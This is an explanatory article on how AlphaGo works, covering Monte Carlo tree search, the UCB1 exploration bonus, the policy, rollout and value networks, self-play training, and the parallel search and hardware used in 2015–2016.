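# AlphaGo's tree search and its exploration bonus, and the 2016 match against Lee Sedol

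## Why was Go hard for computers, and what is Monte Carlo tree search?

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built the program. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professional players, by four games to one. It chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many continuations of the game and tries more of them for moves that look promising. Neural networks trained on games of Go suggested likely moves and estimated who was ahead. At each step, the search added an exploration bonus to each move's estimated value and examined the move with the highest total. The bonus was large for moves the search had hardly tried. Such bonuses come from an older mathematical problem about slot machines, and AlphaGo's version differs from the classical one.

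### A game too large to search

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but when a connected group has no empty point next to it, the opponent captures it and takes it off the board. Each player aims to securely surround empty points, called territory. The game ends when both players pass. Because Black moves first, White gets extra points called komi, which was 7.5 in AlphaGo's games. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places several handicap stones before White's first move. As amateurs improve, their ranks count down through the kyu grades and then up through the dan grades. The gap between two players' ranks is roughly the number of handicap stones that makes an even fight. Professionals have a separate dan scale, with 9 dan at the top.

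In principle, a computer could play Go perfectly using minimax search. It would list every continuation to the end of the game, mark each final position as a win or a loss, and work backwards, assuming that each player always picks their best move. This means checking about b^d continuations, where b is the number of legal moves in a position (the breadth) and d is the length of the game (the depth). *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives a breadth of about 250 and a depth of about 150 for Go, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. Go therefore has about 10^360 continuations, and chess about 10^123. A computer that had checked a billion billion continuations every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36 by now.

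Other estimates differ. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012) gives about 200 possible moves a turn and 300 turns a game, while *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives more than 250 moves and about 350 turns. By any of these estimates, the game is far too large to search exhaustively.

But chess also has too many possible games to search exhaustively, and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chess programs look some moves ahead, stop, and score the position they have reached with an evaluation function. A simple one adds up the value of the pieces and adjusts for where they stand. Nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go. A single stone is worth very little by itself. The value of a position depends on which groups of stones will eventually live or die, and a stone from the opening can decide that hundreds of moves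 later. Counting territory does not help much either, because a player who is behind in territory often has a better strategic position to compensate. According to Gelly and colleagues, the best known evaluation functions judged positions at the level of a beginner.

Early Go programs relied on patterns, often made by hand, with a little tactical search and hardly any search of the whole board. Müller (2015) reports in *Computer Go Research* that Goliath won against people with 17 handicap stones in 1991, and Handtalk with 13 in 1995.

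The solution was to drop the evaluation function. Starting from the current position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and starts again. Each of these games is called a rollout. Scoring a finished game is easy, so the program needs only the rules. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, random play leads to a win 73% of the time after move A and 54% of the time after move B, so A is probably better.

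Plain averaging of random rollouts reached only weak amateur level in Go by itself, probably because it can badly overrate a move that has one strong reply. Suppose a move wins against nineteen of the opponent's replies and loses to the twentieth. Random play finds the twentieth reply one time in twenty, so the move looks excellent, but a competent opponent would find that reply at once. Averaging also wastes effort by giving hopeless moves as many rollouts as good ones. To do better, a program has to decide where its next rollout will be most useful.

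### Slot machines and UCB1

Statisticians had long studied that decision in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit problem (a "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine). A player faces K slot machines, each of which pays out at random around its own fixed average, which the player does not know. Any play used to learn about a poor machine could have gone to a good one, but a player who stops exploring too early may settle on the wrong machine forever.

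Regret measures how well a strategy copes. It is the payoff a player loses by not having chosen the best machine every time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, define it after n plays as

$$\mu^* n - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mu_j \, \mathbb{E}[T_j(n)]$$

where μ* is the average payoff of the best machine, μ_j that of machine j, and E[T_j(n)] the number of times the strategy can be expected to have played machine j. A player who picks a machine at random on a fixed tenth of all plays goes on making the same mistakes at the same rate, and the regret grows in proportion to n. Lai and Robbins had proved in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, the best possible growth is logarithmic: multiplying the number of plays by ten adds only a constant amount of regret.

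Auer and colleagues gave a very simple rule that achieves logarithmic growth, and named it UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". Play every machine once. After that, always play the machine with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{s_j}}$$

Here x̄_j is the average payoff so far from machine j, s_j is the number of times the player has tried it, and n is the total number of plays on all machines. The square root is the exploration bonus.

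The bonus is a margin of error. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of s plays falls short of the true average by c or more with probability at most e^(−2sc²). Substituting the bonus for c gives n^(−4), which is tiny even for moderately large n. The machine's true average is therefore almost certainly no higher than the sum of its observed average and the bonus. A machine can have the highest sum because it is good or because the player knows little about it, and playing it makes sense in either case.

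As a player tries a machine, s_j grows and the margin of error narrows; four times as many plays halve the bonus. Suppose that after 100 plays machine A has an average of 0.6 from 80 tries and machine B an average of 0.5 from 20. The bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68, which puts B ahead by 1.18 to 0.94. If B's average stays at 0.5, a player following UCB1 plays B another 29 times before returning to A. The ln n in the numerator raises the bonus of a machine that isn't being played, so every machine is eventually tried again. The bonus rises slowly because a logarithm grows slowly, and this keeps the regret low.

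Auer and colleagues proved a loose bound on UCB1's regret, which stays below 8 ln n times the sum of 1/Δ_j over the inferior machines, plus a constant, where Δ_j is the amount by which machine j falls short of the best. They also tried a variant that accounts for how much each machine's payoffs vary, but could not prove a regret bound for it. As often happens in this subject, the formula without a proof worked better, beating UCB1 in essentially all their experiments.

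### Growing the tree

Monte Carlo tree search combines rollouts and bandits. The program keeps a tree in memory, in which the root is the current position and each branch is a move. For each position in the tree, it stores how many simulations have passed through that position and how many of those Black won. A simulation is one pass from the root down to a leaf and back up with the result, and it has four steps.

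Take a toy game in which Black is to move and has three options. The program has run ten simulations, and UCB1 gives these scores:

| Move | Black's wins / tries | Average | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.76 |
| B | 2 / 3 | 0.67 | 1.24 | 1.91 |
| C | 0 / 2 | 0.00 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The first step is selection. B has the highest sum, so the simulation goes down to B, where it is White's turn. White has two replies in this game, X and Y. The program has tried each once, and Black won after X and lost after Y. (The other win in B's record comes from the simulation that first added B to the tree.) X and Y have equal bonuses, and the search scores moves from White's side on White's turn, so it goes to Y. Nothing in the tree lies below Y.

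Next, in the expansion step, the program adds one new position to the tree, the one after some Black move Z. In the evaluation step, it plays a rollout from Z to the end of the game. Suppose Black loses. The program keeps only this result and discards the rollout's moves. In the last step, backup, it adds one try and no win to the record of every position on the path. Z now has 0 wins in 1 try, Y has 0 in 2 and B has 2 in 4.

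After eleven simulations, A scores 1.78, B 1.59 and C 1.55, so the next simulation goes through A. After thousands more, the tree is deeper under the good moves than under the bad ones. Concentrating simulations on the better moves also fixes the flaw in plain averaging. If White has one reply that refutes B, selection at White's turn will send more and more simulations to that reply, and B's average will fall towards its true value against a good opponent.

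When time runs out, the program must choose a move. Picking the one with the highest average result is risky, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, because 7 wins in 10 tries is far weaker evidence than 65,000 in 100,000. Programs therefore usually play the move with the most wins or, as AlphaGo did, the most visits.

In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed treating every position in the tree as a separate bandit problem, with the moves as its slot machines. They called the method UCT, "UCB applied to trees". A slot machine's average payoff is fixed, but a move's drifts as the search below it improves and the replies get better, which complicates the extension from one bandit to a tree. Kocsis and Szepesvári allowed for the drift by replacing UCB1's bonus with 2C_p√(ln n / s), where C_p is a constant that has to be large enough (1/√2 gives UCB1's original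 bonus). They stated that the chance of choosing a wrong move at the root then falls to zero as simulations accumulate, but they left out most of the proofs for lack of space, and later work found the argument inadequate.

In tests on artificial game trees with random values, UCT converged on the correct move after about as many steps as alpha-beta search, the pruned form of minimax that chess programs use. Plain Monte Carlo sampling levelled off at a substantial error rate. The tests used a modified version of the theorem's bonus, with the exponent changed so that the bonus shrank with depth in the tree.

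MoGo, a French program and one of the first strong Go programs to use tree search, gathered extra statistics with a shortcut called RAVE, which credited a move with every simulation in which it was played at any later point, not only those in which it was played next. Gelly and colleagues report that with RAVE switched on, MoGo played best with the exploration constant set to zero, which removed the exploration bonus entirely. They attribute this to RAVE updating the estimates even of moves the search has not selected, so that using a simulation to explore those moves yields little. Most positions in a Go tree receive only a few visits, so a guarantee about the long run is of little use for them.

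### Computer Go in 2015

Even so, the new method made Go programs much stronger. The strongest classical programs had ranked around 6 kyu on KGS, an online server where people and programs play each other. By 2012 Zen, a Japanese program, had reached 4 dan there, in the top 5% of some 30,000 ranked players. In 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, had beaten a 9-dan professional without a handicap on the small 9 by 9 board.

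Silver and colleagues compared the leading Go programs at the end of 2015, allowing about five seconds a move. They used Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. A player with a 230-point lead wins about 79% of games, and that lead corresponds to roughly one amateur rank.

| Program | Search | Best KGS rank | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (commercial) | Monte Carlo tree search | 6 dan | 1929 |
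| Zen (commercial) | Monte Carlo tree search | 6 dan | 1888 |
| Pachi (open source) | Monte Carlo tree search | 2 dan | 1298 |
| Fuego (open source) | Monte Carlo tree search | none listed | 1148 |
| GnuGo (open source) | older methods | 5 kyu | 431 |

On the same scale Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, stood at 2908, more than four amateur ranks above Crazy Stone.

The best of these programs had learned from records of expert games which moves a strong player was likely to make. They used these predictions to narrow the search to a few candidates and to make the rollouts less random. MoGo, for instance, looked up the pattern of stones around a candidate point in a database and counted how often experts had played there when the pattern came up. It then entered this frequency in the tree as if it came from simulations already run. These predictors were shallow, meaning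 that they added up weighted features of the position and had no deeper layers to combine them.

Against professionals the programs still needed a large handicap. MoGo first beat one on the full board in 2008, with a nine-stone handicap. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that it ran on an 800-node supercomputer. By 2012 four stones were enough, but then progress stalled. Crazy Stone beat the 9-dan Yoda Norimoto with four stones in 2014. The game record, *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*, shows it ten points ahead on the board with three small moves left to play. It then lost seven points by filling in its own territory and won by two and a half. A search that counts wins and ignores margins does not avoid such losses if it still expects to win. In March 2015 the leading professional Cho Chikun lost to the Korean program DolBaram at four stones and beat another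 program at three. Power (2015), in *The Power Report*, identifies the program he beat as Zen; Uberdude (2016), in the Go forum thread *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p*, says it was Crazy Stone. Top amateurs could still compete with the programs without any handicap. Before an even match with Zen in 2015, the German 6-dan Franz-Josef Dickhut told codecentric (2015), the company the match was named after, that he would bet on winning 3–1.

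According to Silver and colleagues, people thought a win over a professional on even terms was at least a decade away. Of the three works they cite for this, two date from 2000 and 2002, before Monte Carlo tree search existed, and the third is a magazine article from 2014. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had developed Fuego, said in 2014 that progress had slowed and that programs would "eventually" match the grand masters, but they gave no date. Results in handicap games suggest that a decade was a fair guess. Zen first won with a three-stone handicap in March 2016, about four years after programs had begun to win with four stones. At that pace, programs would not have won on even terms until the late 2020s.

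## What did AlphaGo's neural networks learn, and from what data?

AlphaGo kept the tree search of earlier Go programs and replaced their shallow predictors with deep neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers that feed into one another. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the output closer to a target. The version that Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* had four learned parts, trained in this order: a policy network that imitates human players, a much faster and cruder imitator for rollouts, a policy network that improved by playing against itself, and a value network that predicts the winner.

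### Imitating human players

The first network learned to predict which move a strong player would make. The team trained it on positions from 160,000 games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the KGS server. The games yielded 29.4 million positions, each paired with the move the human chose, and the team set aside one million of them for testing.

The network takes in a position as 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers. Three of them show where the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points are. Most of the others hold facts that follow directly from the rules, such as how recently each stone was played and how many stones a move would capture. In the first 12 of the network's 13 layers, small filters apply the same formula at every point of the board to the values in the patch around it. The patch is 5 by 5 points in the first layer and 3 by 3 in the other 11. Each layer extends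 the reach of the one before, so by the twelfth the values at a point can depend on stones up to 13 lines away. The last layer gives every point a single score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

For each training position s and human move a, the weights σ change according to

$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma}$$

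where p_σ(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to the move. This shifts every weight in the direction that makes the human's move more likely, at the expense of all the others. The logarithm makes the correction larger when the move came as a surprise. If the network had given it 5%, the upward push on its score is 0.95; if it had given 90%, the push is only 0.10. The rule takes no account of who won, so a blunder counts as much as a brilliant move. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

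The network predicted the human move in 57.0% of the test positions. Silver and colleagues compare this with 44.4%, the best result from any other research group, reported in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014). This comparison overstates the advance. Several members of the AlphaGo team had already reached 55.2% with a 12-layer network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014). Clark and Storkey had also withheld the previous moves from their network so that it would not rely on shortcuts like "play near the last move". In the AlphaGo team's own tests, a network that received only the stones on the board scored 47.6%, and adding the move history raised this to 54.7%.

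An accuracy of 57% is reasonable for this task, because many positions have several good moves and experts disagree about them. A 6-dan player who tried the same task for Maddison and colleagues matched the expert about 52% of the time, plus or minus six percentage points. For a search, ranking the expert's move near the top matters more than ranking it first. Maddison and colleagues' network placed it among the ten most likely moves in 94% of positions, out of about 250 legal moves.

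In matches, AlphaGo used a smaller network than the one that scored 57.0%. To get that score, the team averaged the larger network's predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which is slow. The match version evaluated only one orientation. The win rates below are against the match version, first with the networks choosing moves directly and then with each one inside AlphaGo's search.

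| Policy network | Accuracy | Time per position | Wins without search | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 filters per layer, one orientation (match version) | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 filters, one orientation | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 filters, average of eight orientations | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

Without search, half a percentage point of accuracy was enough to win two games out of three. With search, the most accurate network lost almost every game because it was more than ten times slower. (Elsewhere in the paper, Silver and colleagues give the policy network's time as 3 ms.)

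### The rollout policy

Even 3 ms is far too slow for rollouts. A rollout of 300 moves would take almost a second, and a search needs thousands of them. So the team trained a second imitator with no deep layers at all. It describes each candidate move a by a list φ(s, a) of about 110,000 yes-or-no features, nearly all of them small patterns of stones around the candidate point or around the previous move. A few handmade features encode common sense, for example whether the move saves stones from capture. The policy adds up the weights π of the features that are present and applies a softmax:

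$$p_\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\pi \cdot \varphi(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\pi \cdot \varphi(s,b)}}$$

The training rule is the same as for the policy network. For a formula this simple, it works out to

$$\Delta\pi \propto \varphi(s,a) - \sum_b p_\pi(b \mid s)\,\varphi(s,b)$$

which is the features of the human's move minus the average features of the moves the policy expected. The data were 8 million positions from Tygem, another Go server. The rollout policy predicts only 24.2% of expert moves, but it needs just 2 microseconds to pick one. That is about 1,500 times faster than the policy network, and a 300-move rollout takes less than a millisecond.

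### Learning from self-play

Matching human moves is only a stand-in for winning. The team therefore copied the supervised network and trained the copy to win by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The copy's weights, ρ, started out equal to the supervised network's weights, σ. In each round, the current network played 128 games against an earlier version of itself, drawn at random from a pool. The team added the current version to the pool every 500 rounds. Always playing the latest version could have produced a network that beat that opponent but few others.

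At the end of a game, the result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The update for the move a_t in position s_t is

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

This update is the imitation rule multiplied by the game's result, so it makes every move from a won game more likely and every move from a lost game less likely.

A game's result is a crude signal, because a lost game contains many good moves and a won game many bad ones. Dwarkesh's *Eric Jang*, a set of notes on a later rebuild of AlphaGo, illustrates the noise with two evenly matched policies that play 100 games of about 300 moves each. Perhaps one game is decided by a better move, and the others by chance. The method still works because the effects of chance cancel out over many games, and AlphaGo's policy network played 1.28 million of them in a day on 50 GPUs. Silver and colleagues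 also reduced the noise by replacing z with z − v(s), where v(s) is the expected result from the position. If v(s) is 0.9, a win counts for only 0.1, while a loss counts for −1.9. They could do this only on a second run of the whole training process, once they had a value network to supply v(s), and it helped a little.

The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised network. Without any search, it also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations a move. Silver and colleagues compared this with the 11% that Maddison and colleagues' network had scored against Pachi. But reinforcement learning does not account for the whole difference, since AlphaGo's supervised network, also without search, won 55% of its games against Pachi even when Pachi ran 400,000 simulations a move.

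Tree search played no part in this training. In AlphaGo's self-play games, both sides sampled their moves straight from a policy network. The survey *Beyond Games* (2023) cites AlphaGo as an example of combining supervised training with improvement by tree search, but that description fits AlphaGo's successors better. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) compared training with and without tree search on Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. They trained two copies of the same network, one with AlphaGo's reinforcement rule and the other to imitate the moves that a tree search chose with the network's help. The second copy improved faster and more steadily, and became the stronger player. They attribute this to the search considering several replies to each move, which makes its plans less tailored to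 one opponent.

### Predicting the winner

The value network estimates how a game will end. For any policy p, the value of a position is the average result when both sides choose their moves with p from there on:

$$v^{p}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[z_t \mid s_t = s,\; a_{t \ldots T} \sim p\right]$$

Ideally, p would be perfect play. Since nobody has a perfect player, the team used the strongest policy it had, the self-play network. The value network is built much like the policy networks, but its output is a single number between −1 and 1. It also has one extra input, the colour of the player to move, which matters because White receives komi. Its weights θ change according to

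$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial v_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\,\bigl(z - v_\theta(s)\bigr)$$

If the network outputs 0.2 for a position and the player to move wins, the error is 0.8, and training adjusts the weights to raise the output. Over many positions, these adjustments minimise the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between prediction and result.

Training failed when it used every position from the KGS games, labelled with the result of its game. The error fell to 0.19 on the training positions but never got below 0.37 on test positions. This gap is a sign of overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

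This happened because positions from the same game are not independent. If White wins a 200-move game, the game supplies 200 training examples with the same label, each differing from the next by a single stone. An unusual arrangement of stones in one corner may stay on the board from move 30 to the end. A network that links this arrangement to "White wins" gets some 170 examples right without evaluating who is ahead, and the link is useless in any other game. The KGS data contained 29.4 million examples but only 160,000 results. The layer sizes that Silver and colleagues give imply that the value network had about four million weights, which is plenty for memorising 160,000 results.

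Taking one position from each KGS game would have removed the correlation but left only 160,000 examples. Anthony and colleagues put the minimum for avoiding severe overfitting at more than 100,000 independent samples, even for Hex on a 9 by 9 board. The team instead used self-play to generate more than 30 million new games and kept one position from each. Memorising a feature of one game now helped with only one example in 30 million, so the network had to learn patterns that hold across games to lower its error. Its error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set.

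The gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. This is better evidence of improvement than the fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234, because the second test set consisted of self-play positions, which may be easier or harder to predict than human ones. Silver and colleagues also tested the finished network on positions from human expert games. It was more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts with the fast policy at every stage of the game. It came close to the accuracy of 100 rollouts with the self-play network, using 15,000 times less computation.

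Each of the 30 million games had three phases. The supervised network played the opening moves, up to a randomly chosen point. The next move was chosen at random from all legal moves. The self-play network then played both sides to the end. The team recorded the position just after the random move and the final result. The first two phases made the positions more varied. The result was still a fair sample of the value the team wanted, because the self-play network had chosen every move after the recorded position.

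None of these games used search either, so the play was much weaker than AlphaGo's own. Skipping search was probably still worthwhile. Wu (2019), who wrote the Go program KataGo, points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that a value network gets "only one noisy binary result per entire game". With a fixed amount of computing, it is likely to learn more from many quick games than from a few careful ones, and Wu cites AlphaGo's value network as an example.

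### Why the weaker policy guided the search

AlphaGo's search uses a prior for each move, which influences how much the search explores that move. AlphaGo played better with priors from the supervised network than with priors from the self-play network, even though the self-play network beat the supervised network in four out of five games. The value network, however, gave better results when trained on the self-play network's games than on the supervised network's. The self-play network therefore supplied training data for the value network but never chose a move in AlphaGo's matches.

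The result for the value network makes sense because a value network should predict what happens under good play, and stronger players come closer to that. Silver and colleagues write that the result for the priors is "presumably" because humans pick a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. This is a conjecture, as they did not measure how diverse the two networks' suggestions were. They also give no win rates for either comparison.

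It does fit the training rules. If experts split 50–30–20 between three moves in similar positions, the imitation rule pushes the network towards those proportions. The reinforcement rule has no such target, so if one move wins slightly more often, its probability tends to keep growing at the expense of the other two. This does no harm when the network plays alone, but a search is meant to catch the network's mistakes. If the favourite is bad and the right move has a prior near zero, the search will take a long time to reach it. Anthony and colleagues make a similar point about Hex. A network that guides a search has to rate even the moves it would not play, because the search uses all of its ratings.

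Some evidence comes from other games. In *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) trained one policy to imitate the spread of moves that a tree search had examined, and another to pick the moves with the best expected results. The second policy was stronger when it played alone, and concentrated its probability on fewer moves. Inside a tree search, the imitating policy did better in eight of ten tests, from Connect 4 to Hex, and equally well in the other two, though many of the differences were small. AlphaGo showed the same pattern. But Soemers and colleagues used the policies to choose moves in rollouts and did not compare them as priors, and none of their games was Go.

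Another possible explanation is that the self-play network was merely overconfident. AlphaGo passed its priors through a temperature setting, which makes a set of probabilities flatter or sharper without changing their order. If overconfidence was the problem, a different temperature might have made up much of the difference. Silver and colleagues do not report whether they tried one.

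## How does AlphaGo search for one move?

AlphaGo's search has the same four steps as earlier Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS): selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. The policy network's priors guide selection, and evaluation uses both the value network and rollouts. The networks take longer to process one position than a processor takes to run a whole rollout, so the processors would be idle most of the time if every simulation waited for the networks. Silver and colleagues therefore used a method they call asynchronous policy and value MCTS, in which simulations continue without waiting and the program adds the networks' results to the tree as they arrive.

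### What the tree stores

An edge is a legal move a from a position s in the tree. Each edge holds six numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(s, a) | the move's prior |
| N_r(s, a) | number of rollouts that have passed through the edge |
| W_r(s, a) | total of their results, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss |
| N_v(s, a) | number of value network evaluations from positions below the edge |
| W_v(s, a) | total of those evaluations |
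| Q(s, a) | combined average, the move's estimated value |

The program counts rollouts and network evaluations separately because they arrive at different times and in different numbers. It combines the two averages into

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{W_v(s,a)}{N_v(s,a)} + \lambda\,\frac{W_r(s,a)}{N_r(s,a)}$$

In AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui in October 2015, the mixing parameter λ was 0.5, so the two averages had equal weight. All totals are from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is at s. A Q of 1 means a certain win for that player, −1 a certain loss and 0 an even chance.

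### One simulation

A simulation starts at the root and, at each position, takes the edge with the highest sum of Q and the exploration bonus. The bonus is large for moves with a high prior and few rollouts, so priors matter most early in a search and give way to Q as results accumulate. AlphaGo does not use RAVE, the shortcut that had helped MoGo. According to Silver and colleagues, RAVE brought no additional benefit once a policy network supplied the priors.

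The descent ends at a leaf, the first position on the path that the program has not yet added to the tree. The program puts the leaf in a queue for the value network, unless the network has already evaluated it. Without waiting for the output, it plays a rollout from the leaf to the end of the game. Together, the network's estimate v_θ and the rollout's result z_L give the leaf evaluation

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda\,z_L$$

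The two estimates have different weaknesses. A rollout ends in a finished game with an exact score, but a weak policy chooses its moves. The value network predicts how a game between much stronger players would end, but it may be wrong.

Rollouts also reuse moves from the tree search. At each step of the descent, the program saves the most probable move in a table, along with the patterns of stones around that move and the previous one. If the same patterns appear in a rollout, the program plays the saved move with high probability. This lets rollouts include good replies that the fast policy would not have chosen.

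In the backup step, the program goes back along the path, adding 1 to N_r and the rollout's result to W_r on every edge. When the value network's output arrives, a second pass adds 1 to N_v and the output to W_v. Black and White alternate along the path, so a win for Black counts as +1 on Black's edges and −1 on White's.

Most simulations do not enlarge the tree. The program adds a leaf only when the number of rollouts through the edge leading to it exceeds a threshold, listed as 40 in AlphaGo's table of parameters. Until then, each visit produces another rollout from the same leaf. Because the policy network must evaluate every position in the tree, the program adjusts the threshold during the search so that the tree grows only as fast as the GPUs can process new positions.

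### An example of backup

Suppose a simulation follows three edges: a Black move from the root, White's reply, and another Black move that leads to a leaf no simulation has reached before. Black wins the rollout. The value network judges a position from the viewpoint of the player to move, which is White, and its output is −0.2. For Black, this counts as +0.2. The two backup passes change the edges as follows:

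| Edge | Rollouts (N_r, W_r) | Value network (N_v, W_v) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Black | 400, +80 → 401, +81 | 50, +5.0 → 51, +5.2 | 0.150 → 0.152 |
| 2, White | 100, −10 → 101, −11 | 9, −0.9 → 10, −1.1 | −0.100 → −0.109 |
| 3, Black | 0, 0 → 1, +1 | 0, 0 → 1, +0.2 | none → 0.600 |

Edge 3 has no other results, so its Q is the leaf evaluation, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Black's first move now looks slightly better and White's reply slightly worse, so later simulations are slightly less likely to choose that reply. Edge 1's Q hardly changes because it already has 400 rollouts.

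A second visit to the leaf would add another rollout but, on the most natural reading of the paper, no further network evaluation. After 40 visits, edge 3 would hold 40 rollout results and one evaluation. With λ at 0.5, that evaluation would count as much as all 40 rollouts together. Silver and colleagues give a simpler formula in the main text of their paper, in which Q is the average of V over all simulations. This formula agrees with the detailed algorithm only if every simulation adds one rollout result and one network evaluation.

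The program feeds each position to a network in one randomly chosen orientation. If the value network evaluates some shapes inaccurately in certain orientations, these errors partly cancel out in the averages higher up the tree.

### Forty simulations at once

AlphaGo ran 40 search threads, which are sequences of instructions that a computer runs at the same time. Each thread ran its own simulations, and all the threads shared one tree.

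Another thread may reach a newly added position before the policy network has processed it, so AlphaGo first assigns provisional priors from a faster model, the tree policy. Like the rollout policy, the tree policy adds up the weights of small patterns, but it has about 32,000 more features, most of them larger patterns around the candidate move. Once the policy network has computed its probabilities, they replace the provisional priors.

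The program adjusts these probabilities with a softmax temperature β of 0.67 before storing them. It is unclear whether this flattens or sharpens them. Silver and colleagues write β as an exponent on the policy, and raising probabilities to the power 0.67 flattens them. But under the usual definition of a softmax temperature, the exponent would be 1/0.67, which sharpens them. If the network considers one move six times as likely as another, flattening reduces the ratio to 3.3 and sharpening increases it to 14.5.

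Threads that start at about the same time see the same statistics, so they would tend to follow the same path and duplicate each other's work. AlphaGo reduces this with virtual loss. As soon as a simulation takes an edge, the program records three lost rollouts there, adding 3 to N_r and subtracting 3 from W_r. When the rollout ends, the program replaces the three losses with the actual result. *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik, 2008) credits the idea to Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone.

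In the example above, edge 1 would temporarily have 403 rollouts with a total of 77. Its rollout average would fall only from 0.20 to 0.19, so other threads would probably still choose it. Edge 3 would have three rollouts, all losses, for an average of −1, the lowest possible, and other threads would most likely choose different edges until the result came in. Virtual loss therefore spreads threads out when moves have few rollouts, while still letting many threads explore a move that is clearly good.

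Chaslot and colleagues tested several ways of using 16 threads in their program Mango, on a 13 by 13 board. They measured how many times longer a single thread would have to think to play equally well:

| Method | Gain from 16 threads |
|---|---|
| All threads play rollouts from the same leaf | 2.4 |
| One shared tree, no virtual loss | 3.3 |
| One shared tree, with virtual loss | 8.5 |
| Sixteen separate trees, added up at the end | 14.9 |

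Separate trees did best in Mango, but AlphaGo used a shared tree, probably because of its networks. Mango relied on rollouts alone, whereas separate trees in AlphaGo would have sent many of the same positions to the GPUs repeatedly. The advantage of separate trees may also have been specific to Mango's settings, since the two methods performed about equally well with four threads on a 9 by 9 board.

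*An Analysis of Virtual Loss in Parallel MCTS* reports that virtual loss made a parallel search perform worse on a problem from high-energy physics. *Watch the Unobserved* (2018) proposes another method, which outperformed existing techniques on Atari games and whose speed-up grew in proportion to the number of parallel workers.

AlphaGo Zero, the program's 2017 successor, also used virtual loss to evaluate positions in batches, which specialised processors handle more efficiently. The original AlphaGo sent positions to its networks one at a time to keep each wait short. With virtual loss, a program can collect several different leaves for a batch before it has any results. Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero*, an essay by a practitioner, estimates that this let the search spread over about 50 times as much parallel work.

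Threads can also interfere with each other when they update the same edge. Suppose two threads both read a total of 80. One adds a win and writes 81, and the other adds a loss and writes 79. Whichever writes last wipes out the other's result. A program can prevent this by locking the tree while one thread uses it, but then the other threads have to wait. Chaslot and colleagues point out that if a thread spends x per cent of its time in the tree, a lock limits the speed-up to 100/x.

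In *A Lock-free Multithreaded Monte-Carlo Tree Search Algorithm*, Enzenberger and Müller measured how locking limits Fuego's speed. On the full board, Fuego spent about 69% of its time on rollouts and the other 31% in the tree, which limits the speedup with locking to a factor of about 3.2. The locked version stopped improving after three threads, while the lock-free version improved up to seven. Without locks, a result is occasionally lost, but they ignored this because it makes little difference to the averages. AlphaGo's threads also update the tree without locks.

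### The hardware in 2015

The single-machine version of AlphaGo ran its search threads and rollouts on 48 CPUs and its neural networks on 8 GPUs. Two GPUs ran the policy network and six ran the value network. This split suits the algorithm, because the search sends a leaf to the value network on its first visit but to the policy network only after about 40 visits.

The published speeds give a rough estimate of the size of a search. Each thread could play about 1,000 rollouts a second from an empty board, so 40 threads could play about 40,000. The policy network took 3 to 5 milliseconds per position, so two GPUs could run it on only 400 to 700 positions a second, and the tree could not grow faster than that for long. In five seconds, AlphaGo would have played up to 200,000 rollouts but added only 2,000 to 3,500 positions to its tree. Silver and colleagues report that it evaluated thousands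 of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov.

AlphaGo's search needed both CPUs and GPUs to play at full strength. With two seconds a move, the full single-machine version had an Elo rating of 2890. Its rating fell to 2203 with one search thread instead of 40, and to 2181 with one GPU instead of eight.

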